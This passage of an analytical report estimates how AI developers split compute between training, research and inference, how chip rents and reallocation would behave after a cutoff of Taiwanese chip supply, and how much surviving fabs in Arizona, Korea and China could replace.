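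### Where developers spend their compute

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before that run, developers also use chips to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, and train models that never reach the public. Companies usually report all of this together as research and development (R&D). The other main use of chips is inference, which means running models to serve users.

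Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. For the Chinese firms, they took the training compute of each released model, priced it at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, and divided the total by the company's R&D compute spending. The table adds Epoch AI's figures for inference.

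| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |

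The last column covers slightly different periods for the two Chinese firms. If inference is included, final training runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, 18% of MiniMax's and 12% of Z.ai's.

These figures are all approximate. OpenAI's come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's inference spending from a reported profit margin. MiniMax's high share depends on its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them, its share of R&D compute falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

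A final run's share of spending also understates its share of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would have accounted for 9.6% of its R&D computing spending but 17.5% of the computation.

For 2026, total spending on compute is clearer than how it was split between R&D and inference. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. R&D and inference are also getting harder to separate, since researchers now use the models heavily themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

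### Why the largest run takes so little

GPT-4.5 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours, which cost roughly $400 million, or 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

GPT-4.5's training run used a much larger share of OpenAI's chips while it lasted than it did over the full year. OpenAI's stock of chips nearly quadrupled during 2024, so the company probably had around 200,000 H100e in the middle of the year. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied between a fifth and a half of them. The yearly share is low partly because the run lasted only a few months, and partly because many of the year's chips arrived after it had begun.

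A cutoff would remove the second of these reasons, because a developer with a fixed stock could plan a run around all the chips it will ever have. But it would still need chips to serve customers and to run experiments, since a developer that commits most of its compute to one run wants to know beforehand that the recipe works.

### What a chip is worth when no more are coming

The true cost of training on a chip is what its owner could earn from the best alternative use, even if they bought the chip years ago. Rental prices reflect this cost, and they rose sharply in 2026 even though new chips were still arriving in record numbers.

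According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips for immediate rental sold out, and some customers sublet parts of their clusters. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, when the chip was the best available. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), puts Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days, and attributes outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI to the shortage. A developer can ration its service by accepting outages, cancelling products or limiting how much each customer uses, without raising its listed prices.

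Anthropic leased Colossus 1 because demand for its models had outgrown its supply of chips. The lease runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost far more than its multi-year contracts. This spending and a $2 billion charge for matching donations turned an operating profit into a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

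The rise could be much steeper after a cutoff. Suppose the quantity of computing that customers want at a price P is

Q = A × P^(−ε),

where A is the overall level of demand and ε, the price elasticity, measures how strongly customers react to price. If supply is fixed and A grows by a factor m, the price has to rise by a factor of m^(1/ε). When demand triples and ε is 1, the price triples. If customers are less sensitive and ε is 0.5, it rises ninefold, and if ε is 2, by only 1.7 times. SemiAnalysis thinks demand is fairly insensitive for now, since it puts the value of AI tools to their users at five to ten times what they cost.

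Better software would let each chip serve more people, but chip rents may not fall as a result. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that the cost of computing has been falling fast while usage has grown even faster. Developers would also have a lot of money to bid for existing chips. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and much of that could no longer be spent on new chips.

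These prices make large training runs expensive even for a company that owns its chips, because it gives up the income from renting them out. A 100-day run on 1.5 million H100e, the size of Colossus 2, takes 3.6 billion H100e-hours. At spring 2026 rental prices, those hours were worth $6 billion to $8.5 billion, depending on whether the chips were Blackwells or H100s. If rents tripled, the company would give up $18 billion to $25 billion for the same run.

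Inference also earns much of the money that pays for training. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about twice its total compute bill, including R&D. OpenAI depends more on investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites reported 2025 figures for OpenAI of $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. For either company, moving chips from customers to training would cut revenue just as chips became more expensive to rent.

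### How many agents could the stock serve?

AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours, use far more computing power than a chat. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

A cutoff in December 2026 would remove the chips due in 2027. If sales would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year without it, the chips sold by the end of 2026 are a little under 40% of the total that would have been sold by the end of 2027. They could run about 12 to 65 million frontier agents if they were used for nothing else, or 6 to 32 million if half of them were training models or running experiments.

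It would not take an extreme rise in demand for inference to absorb every chip in the world. OpenAI alone has around a billion users. If one in ten of them wanted a frontier agent working all the time, they would need 100 million agents, more than the whole stock of chips could run. Most people don't want that today, and cheaper models can do many jobs.

### A smaller model, trained for longer

A developer can reduce this conflict by training a smaller model. Serving a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so a model with half as many parameters takes half as much compute to serve for as long as people use it. However, it has to train on more text to be as good as the larger model.

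A simplified version of the Chinchilla formula shows how much more. With N parameters and D tokens of training data, let the reducible loss be

a/N^α + b/D^α,

with α about 0.35 for both terms, which is close to published estimates. At the size that makes the best use of training compute, the two terms are equal. If the model is then made s times smaller, its data must grow by a factor of

r = (2 − s^α)^(−1/α)

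to keep the loss the same, and its training compute changes by r/s.

| Model size | Training data | Training compute | Serving cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/2.5 | 3.9 | 1.55 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4.1 | 0.25 |

Halving the model's size once takes little extra training compute, but further cuts soon stop being worthwhile. Suppose training the full-sized model takes 1 unit of compute and serving it takes 5, for a total of 6. With a model 2.5 times smaller, training takes 1.55 units and serving takes 2, so the total falls to about 3.6. The developer could use the chips it saves for other training.

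Much of this saving is no longer available, because developers already train models on more text than the formula recommends for their size, as Meta did with the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Finding enough data would also be difficult, since a half-sized version of the model that Colossus 2 could train in 100 days would need about 300 trillion tokens instead of 120 trillion.

Developers can also trade training against inference by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Suppose the quality of an answer is

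b ln C + d ln i,

where C is training compute and i is the inference compute spent on each task. If the model performs n tasks over its life, the developer has to divide a total budget M between C and n × i. The best choice is

C = M × b/(b + d).

If a tenfold increase in compute helps as much in training as in inference, then b = d and each should get half. OpenAI's even split in 2025 is close to this, though its R&D half went mostly to experiments, which the formula doesn't include.

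The best share of compute for training does not depend on M, so a frozen chip supply is not in itself a reason to move compute from inference to training. Keeping each model in service longer is a better reason. A model that stays in service for two years instead of one has twice the lifetime budget, so its training should get twice as much compute.

### Raising the run from 10% to 40%

Consider a developer with 4.4 million H100e, about 11% of the chips now running. It uses 10% of them for its largest run, 40% for experiments and other research, and 50% for inference. In 100 days the run does 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the lower estimate for the largest run so far. If the developer raises the run's share to 40% and keeps the same length, the multiplier is

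k = 40/10 = 4,

and the run reaches 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP. At the old growth rate of fivefold a year, this is worth ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years.

The extra 30% of the chips has to come from research, from inference or from both:

| Source of the extra chips | Left for research | Left for inference | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 10% | 50% | Three quarters of its experiments |
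| Both, in proportion | 27% | 33% | A third of each |
| Inference only | 40% | 20% | 60% of its service |

A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would lose about $11 billion if it cut 60% of its service for 100 days and revenue fell in proportion. Cutting a third would cost about $6 billion. The actual loss should be smaller, because the developer would cut free and low-paying users first and could charge the others more. Taking the chips from research instead would protect revenue but slow the search for better methods.

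The gain of 0.86 years depends on a starting share of 10%, which may be too low. GPT-4.5 probably took around a third of OpenAI's chips while it trained. A run that filled Colossus 2 would take the equivalent of 34% of this developer's chips, and a run that had kept to the past trend would take 38%. If the share starts at a third, raising it to 40% makes the run only 1.2 times as large, which equals about six weeks of growth.

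For the same reason, the gains from reallocation and from pooling can't simply be multiplied. The pooling estimates compared each pool with a run that filled Colossus 2. The five leading developers together have ten times as many chips as that site, but if they put only 40% of their chips into a joint run, it would be four times as large as a run that filled Colossus 2, before any losses from distance.

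### Chips that are better at serving

Some chips would be little use in a large training run, so moving them out of inference would add almost nothing to training. Each copy of a model serving users runs on between one and a few dozen chips and doesn't need to communicate with other copies, whereas a large training run needs fast links between far more chips. GMI Cloud advises customers to use the version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot for inference and small fine-tuning jobs, because clusters of these cards slow down badly beyond two to four GPUs when a job needs heavy communication. GMI Cloud sells both versions of the H100, so it may not be impartial, but its advice fits the experience with mining cards.

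Memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does, because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to generate each token. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but more memory and bandwidth, which makes it reasonable for serving but poor for training. Amazon designed its Inferentia chips specifically for inference.

The newest systems are good at both training and serving, which makes it harder to choose how to use them. SemiAnalysis finds that H100s can still give the best value for training, while Blackwell racks are best for serving the largest models. This is another reason to train on the older chips and serve on the newer ones. Reinforcement learning makes this division less strict, since chips suited to inference can generate the model's attempts at problems during training.

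Contracts commit other chips to serving users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own clouds for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this adds roughly 25% to each developer's compute, but the developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

### Markets, gambles and government orders

In an ordinary market, chips would go to whoever could pay the highest rent. Those outbid would mostly be users with low margins, such as small AI companies and people who run open models as a hobby. The leading developers might gain chips from them, but each developer would still have to weigh training against serving customers who were paying more every month. Its largest run would probably keep using between 10% and 20% of its chips.

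Developers that rent chips would also risk losing access to them. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first. SpaceX could take back Colossus within a quarter under the 90-day clause. A market could therefore shift chips from two of the leading developers to the companies that own the chips.

A developer could instead risk its business on one run, putting perhaps 40% to 60% of its chips into training and hoping that a clearly better model would win back its customers later. It would need enough money to survive until then. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That would cover about two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate, even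 with no revenue, though rising rents would shorten the time. The greater danger is that the developer would lose customers to competitors during the run and could not repeat the run if it failed.

In a crisis, a government could go further by limiting commercial inference by law, compensating the companies, and directing the chips into one project. But the same crisis would increase the government's own need for inference. If a war had caused the cutoff, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would want models for analysis, software and cyber defence. Businesses that had come to rely on AI would also press for exemptions. Even a determined government would probably leave at least a fifth of the chips to serve users.

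The next table shows the multiplier for each case from both starting shares. The equivalent years of growth, at fivefold a year, are in brackets. The shares for the three cases are judgements.

| How the chips are divided | Share in the largest run | Multiplier if the run now takes 10% | Multiplier if it now takes a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 10–20% | 1–2 (0–0.4 years) | 1 (none) |
| One developer's gamble | 40–60% | 4–6 (0.9–1.1 years) | 1.2–1.8 (0.1–0.4 years) |
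| Government order | 60–80% | 6–8 (1.1–1.3 years) | 1.8–2.4 (0.4–0.5 years) |

Without a government order, the multiplier is most plausibly between 1 and 4, equivalent to at most 0.9 years of growth. Reaching the upper end would require both a run that starts small and a developer willing to give up much of its service or research.

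## How much could the remaining chip factories replace?

Pooling, longer runs and reallocation make better use of existing chips, but only factories can add new ones. A cutoff would leave some leading-edge factories running in the United States and South Korea, and many more around the world that use older processes. The older factories can also make AI chips, but those chips are slower and less efficient.

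### Leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan

Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 1.1 million wafers on 5 nm and 3 nm processes in the last quarter of 2025, or 360,000 a month. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, makes 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nm, according to the market-research firm Industrial Info. That is 3% to 8% of the total.

Phones already use much of this output. The 100 million chips in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) are for Apple alone. If they were all phone processors of about 100 mm², making them would take roughly 15,000 wafers a month. The fab's output is therefore probably above the bottom of the range, unless many of the chips are smaller.

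Intel's Fab 52, also in Arizona, has capacity for about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first Arizona fab, according to TrendForce (2025), and its 18A process is more advanced than 4 nm. But its current output is below that capacity, and Intel built it largely for its own processors. Samsung has leading-edge fabs in South Korea. If TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, all other companies together have capacity for about 36,000 wafers a month. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, produced its first 2 nm test transistors in 2025 and is aiming for mass production in 2027, so it would add nothing at first.

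These quantities could replace a substantial share of the supply of AI chips if AI companies got all of them. In 2025 the four American designers used about 10% of the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers produced, and the industry sold about 13 million H100e. Each wafer they used therefore yielded about 34 H100e. At that rate, TSMC's first Arizona fab could supply the logic for 4 to 12 million H100e a year if it made nothing else, or 12% to 37% of the 33 million that the industry will probably sell in 2026.

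### Finishing the chips

TSMC has made Nvidia's Blackwell dies in Arizona (Nvidia, *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*), but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. An American plant that could package them was not due until 2027 or 2028 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*). A cutoff before that plant opens would leave Arizona's dies unpackaged.

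The missing packaging capacity is large. In 2025 the American designers used about 1.5 packaging wafers for every logic wafer, so an Arizona fab that made 20,000 wafers of accelerator dies a month would need about 29,000 packaging wafers a month. TSMC's total CoWoS capacity reached that level only in the second half of 2024.

Packaging lines are quicker to expand than fabs, though. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging firm, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Intel and Samsung have their own packaging methods, but a designer would have to adapt a CoWoS chip to use them.

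Memory would be less of a problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most HBM in South Korea. Some still depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the bottom die in SK Hynix's newest HBM stacks and Micron makes much of its memory. New HBM fabs from SK Hynix and Micron will not reach mass production before 2027, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. But a cutoff would leave far fewer accelerators in need of memory, so the existing HBM lines could probably supply them.

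People are harder to replace. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, and in 2024 about half of its Arizona staff had come from there. The Arizona staff could probably keep an established process running, but they would have trouble developing the next one without their colleagues in Taiwan.

A reasonable guess is that 3% to 10% of former accelerator output would survive in the first year. The share could rise to about 30% once packaging began in Arizona, if a government or high prices redirected the fab's wafers from phones to accelerators.

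### What an older process costs

The next table compares large Nvidia chips made on different processes. Power is for the chip or card alone. The wafer cost ignores defects and waste at the wafer's edge, and is based on wafer prices of about $3,000 at 28 nm, $4,000 at 12 nm and $9,500 at 7 nm, and on Epoch AI's estimate of $18,500 at 4 nm.

| Chip | Process | Chips per H100e | Silicon per H100e (mm²) | Power per H100e (kW) | Wafer cost per H100e |
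|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 (2015) | 28 nm | 145 | 87,000 | 36 | $3,700 |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 7.9 | 6,400 | 2.4 | $360 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 3.2 | 2,600 | 1.3 | $350 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 1 | 814 | 0.7 | $210 |
| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 0.4 | 640 | 0.4 | $170 |

The V100 needs eight times as much silicon as the H100 for the same speed, but that silicon costs less than twice as much because older wafers are cheaper. Most of the extra cost comes from other hardware and electricity. Eight V100s need eight packages, eight sets of memory and many more boards and network links than one H100, and they use more than three times as much electricity.

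Part of the gap comes from old designs. The M40 had no special circuits for multiplying matrices, and today's designers could do much better at 28 nm. Transistor density is a fairer measure of the process itself. It is about 13 million per mm² in the M40, 26 million in the V100, 66 million in the A100 and 98 million in the H100. At the density of the 12 nm V100, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 3,100 mm², 3.8 times the real chip's area. The V100's penalty is 7.9, so a modern design might remove about half of it.

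A new design can do less to reduce energy use. Based on the power savings TSMC advertises for each new process, the same circuit running at the same speed uses about 1.4 times as much power at 7 nm as at 5 nm, 3.7 times as much at 16 nm and 12 times as much at 28 nm. Even a modern 28 nm design might need 8 kW of power for the chips alone to match one H100. A 7 nm chip would be a tolerable substitute and a 14 nm chip an expensive one, while a 28 nm chip would make sense only for special purposes.

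Much of the world's 7 nm capacity also belongs to TSMC and is in Taiwan. Samsung has some in South Korea, and Intel has a lot on its Intel 7 process, which has a similar density. There are more alternatives at 12 to 16 nm, including GlobalFoundries in New York, Samsung, and TSMC's own plants in China and Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* also lists a plant in Dresden, Germany, for 12 to 28 nm chips, under construction since August 2024.

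If governments diverted 100,000 wafers a month to a chip like the V100, and each wafer yielded 45 working dies, the fabs would produce 54 million chips a year. That equals 6.8 million H100e, or about a fifth of likely sales in 2026. But 54 million is nine times as many chips as Nvidia will make this year, and each would need advanced packaging and HBM. Packaging capacity would run out long before wafer capacity at the old fabs. Carmakers and other industries would also lose the wafers they now depend on.

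### China's experience

China is the main real-world example of a country building AI chips without access to leading-edge factories. American export controls keep its companies from using TSMC's best processes and from getting the machines needed to copy them. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, and Huawei's main Chinese chipmaker is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

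Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which Epoch puts at 23 million H100-equivalents. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported a figure of 1.5 million units for Huawei.

Even this production relies on foreign parts. Many logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, came from TSMC through a shell company, and the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI thinks that of the 1.5 million Ascends expected in 2026, about 510,000 will use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or obtained by smuggling, 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can make, and only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

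SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC probably also loses more chips to defects. If defects occur at random, with D of them per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that have none is

Y = e^(−D × A).

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, which implies a defect density (D) of about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, 35% of dies would be free of defects at 400 mm², 18% at 665 mm² and 12% at 800 mm². Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to 400 mm² in the new Ascend 950, which would double the defect-free share. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, because the 70% is an assumption and designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

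The Ascend 950 comes four years after the H100 but has half its 8-bit speed. Assuming an Ascend 950 costs $20,000, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar.

Memory limits Huawei's chip output even more than SMIC does. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia would then produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei (73 × 2.7). By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to ninefold, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. Huawei would make the equivalent of around 1 million H100s that year.

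The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is similarly pessimistic, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for Chinese HBM alone, but not with its estimate of total output, which is about 1/25 of Nvidia's.

After a cutoff, American designers could still buy Korean HBM but would lack logic chips and packaging, which is a different shortage from Huawei's. Huawei's production figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips the rest of the world could make. They are better evidence of what a developer can do with weak chips.

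### Making up for weak chips with large clusters

Huawei compensates by joining many chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips with a fast internal network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will link up to 8,192 chips, and a version with 15,488 should follow a year later.

These numbers make Huawei's systems look somewhat better than they are. In an Nvidia rack, every GPU can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. In the SuperPoD, chips share connections at several levels, so congestion can delay messages between distant chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this affects performance. Live Science's *Computing architecture could make a million AI chips work as one* describes an even larger design, which Huawei has announced but not built. A million Ascend 950s would equal about 500,000 H100e, less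 than half of what Colossus 2 has now.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a better test of its progress. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of the site's buildings, then calculates how many chips would fill them. The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China but has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

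Horinger also uses far more electricity for its computing capacity. Epoch AI puts its IT power at 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100e, compared with about 1.5 kW for an H100 cluster and 0.8 kW for a B200 cluster. The site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. That is at least twice the cost per H100e of a Blackwell site, based on a Blackwell cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. But Epoch AI's cost estimates for Horinger rise almost exactly in proportion to power, so they add little evidence beyond the difference in power use.

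Poor software can leave much of the chips' capacity unused. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames unstable, badly documented tools, but expects that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at extra cost when they have no alternative.

Chinese companies seem to be making progress with domestic AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, equal to about 80,000 H100e. Running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, these chips could do 2.4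 × 10^26 FLOP, half of what was used to train Grok 4 in 2025.

Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China is so strong. After a cutoff, other countries could expect even fewer chips from Huawei.

### Stacking old chips

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, proposed an alternative to leading-edge chips, made by stacking 14 nm logic and 18 nm memory and bonding them directly together. He said this could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips, with 120 trillion operations per second at 2 trillion operations per second per watt.

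Moving data takes a lot of energy, and stacking shortens the distance between logic and memory from millimetres to micrometres. A memory die bonded across the whole face of a logic die can also have far more connections than one placed beside it. The proposal could therefore help most with inference, where memory bandwidth is often the limit.

The claim about energy is harder to believe. At 120 trillion operations per second, eight of these chips would equal one H100 and use about 0.5 kW, less than the H100 does. Matching an H100 with V100s, which are made on a comparable process, takes 2.4 kW. Shorter wires don't reduce the energy the transistors use for arithmetic, which is several times higher at 14 nm than at 4 nm. The figure might be achievable with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but then the comparison should be with the H100's higher speed in those formats. Nobody has published measurements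 from such a chip.

Huawei has a related method, LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic. It is already used in phone chips, and Huawei reports that folding part of its 2026 Kirin processor raised transistor density by 54% and cut power by 41%. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend AI chip until 2030.

Stacking is much harder with large chips. If 70% of small phone dies work, 49% of two-layer stacks will have two good layers. If 12% of 800 mm² dies work, fewer than 2% of stacks will, unless the maker tests the dies first and bonds only good ones. Heat is also a bigger problem, because the lower layer's heat has to escape through the upper one, and an accelerator produces hundreds of watts while a phone chip produces perhaps 10. Stacking might raise the value of old factories in the 2030s, but it would not help in the first years after a cutoff.

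### Moving a design to another factory

A chip design has to be reworked before a different company's fab can make it. Each process has its own rules for the shape and spacing of transistors and wires, and its own library of ready-made circuits. The chip's logic can stay the same, but engineers have to lay it out again and check that signals still arrive on time. The design company also has to pay for a new set of masks, which carry the patterns that the fab prints on each wafer. When Apple ordered its A9 phone processor from both Samsung and TSMC in 2015, it needed two versions of different sizes.

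The layout and checks usually take six months to a year for a large chip. The first wafers spend another three or four months in the fab. If tests then reveal an error, the designer needs new masks for some layers and has to wait again. Customers also want proof that the chips will last, which typically includes running samples hot for 1,000 hours. The whole process takes about 12 to 24 months. AI models could shorten the design work, but not the fabrication or the reliability tests.

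On the old trend, training runs would have grown five- to 25-fold during the 12 to 24 months needed to redesign a chip for a different process. This delay makes TSMC's Arizona site more valuable than its size suggests, because it runs the same 4 nm family of processes that Nvidia's chips already use. Switching between TSMC's own processes is also easier for the fab, since TSMC's 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm lines share 85% to 90% of their tools, according to IFP. Adapting an accelerator to Intel's or Samsung's fabs, or to an older process, would take most of the 12 to 24 months unless a version already existed.

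### Why constant output means slowing growth

Suppose the surviving factories make the same amount of computing power every year. Let S₀ be the installed stock on the day of the cutoff, and φ the surviving yearly output as a share of S₀. After t years, the factories have added φt × S₀, so the stock is

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + φt).

The stock rises in a straight line. Its growth rate is the yearly addition divided by the stock at that time:

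growth rate = φ / (1 + φt).

This falls towards zero as t grows.

If the stock had been tripling every year, two thirds of it arrived in the last year before the cutoff. If 10% of that output survives, then

φ = 0.10 × 2/3 ≈ 0.07.

The stock of chips grows by 7% in the first year but only 5% in the fifth. By the end of that year, it is a third larger than at the start. It takes 15 years to double and another 30 to double again. The table does not account for chips wearing out.

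| Surviving share of output | φ | Stock after 5 years (S₀ = 1) | Stock after 10 years | Growth gained after 5 years, at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.06 years |
| 10% | 0.07 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 years |
| 30% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 years |
| 50% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.6 years |

Even if half of chip production continued, the stock of chips would grow by a smaller percentage in five years than it did in one year before the cutoff. If only 10% continued and 9% of the stock failed each year, new chips would not replace the ones that failed.

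Better chip designs could get more computing power from each wafer, but probably not much more if the manufacturing process stays the same. The silicon needed per H100e fell by only about a fifth from the H100 to the B200. Lower-precision number formats might add further gains.

### How long rebuilding would take

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the first fab began making 4 nm chips in late 2024. It was still increasing production in July 2026, after five years of construction, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The third fab was due to receive its first equipment in September 2027.

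TSMC should be able to build later fabs more quickly, since it now has local suppliers and trained staff. TrendForce (2025) cited a report that TSMC wanted to shorten construction of the second fab to two years. That building is now complete. *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese report on TSMC's third-quarter 2026 earnings call, gives the third quarter of 2027 as the start of 3 nm production there, slightly earlier than planned. A 3 nm fab in Japan should follow in 2028.

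TSMC can build faster in Taiwan than abroad, so a cutoff would take away the place where expansion is easiest. On the same call, the company said it had just decided to add another 3 nm fab in Tainan and expected production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. It also planned 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and only five or six abroad.

TSMC's American plans are still large. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reported that the company's total commitment had reached $265 billion. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no date for production, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reported that TSMC has said Arizona will eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm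 and below. The world would lose much less capacity if a cutoff came after Arizona reached that share.

Emergency spending could speed up factory construction, but the factories also need machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and it sold roughly 50 in 2025. TSMC probably owns about 200, so replacing them at that rate would take about four years, even if no other chipmaker bought any. It could take less time because ASML has been expanding and firms might rescue some machines from Taiwan after an earthquake or an orderly halt, though a rescue is unlikely after a war.

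A fairly fast recovery might therefore keep output at 10% of its former level for two years, then raise it to 30%, 60% and 100% in the next three. The stock would be

1 + 2/3 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0) = 2.4

times its original size after five years. If the largest training run grew in proportion, this would be worth about half a year of growth at the old rate. If the chips had kept tripling, the stock would have been 243 times as large.

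Even if chip output returned to its level before the cutoff, exponential growth would not resume. The stock would grow by 38% in the fifth year, then more slowly each year if output stayed at that level. Output would have to keep growing exponentially for the stock to grow at a steady rate. Part of the growth in output before the cutoff came from AI companies taking a larger share of the world's wafers, and that share cannot exceed 100%. The rest would have to come from building more fabs each year than the year before, and from new generations of processes. Intel, Samsung and Rapidus could develop those without Taiwan, but packaging, memory and the supply of EUV machines would also have to expand at the same pace.

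## Would software progress slow as well?

With few new chips arriving, most further growth in capability would have to come from software. Before a cutoff, training compute grew about fivefold a year and better algorithms made each unit of compute go about three times as far each year, so effective compute grew about 15-fold a year. If software kept improving threefold a year on a fixed stock of chips, capability would still grow, but more slowly, with effective compute growing at 41% (ln 3 / ln 15) of its previous logarithmic rate.

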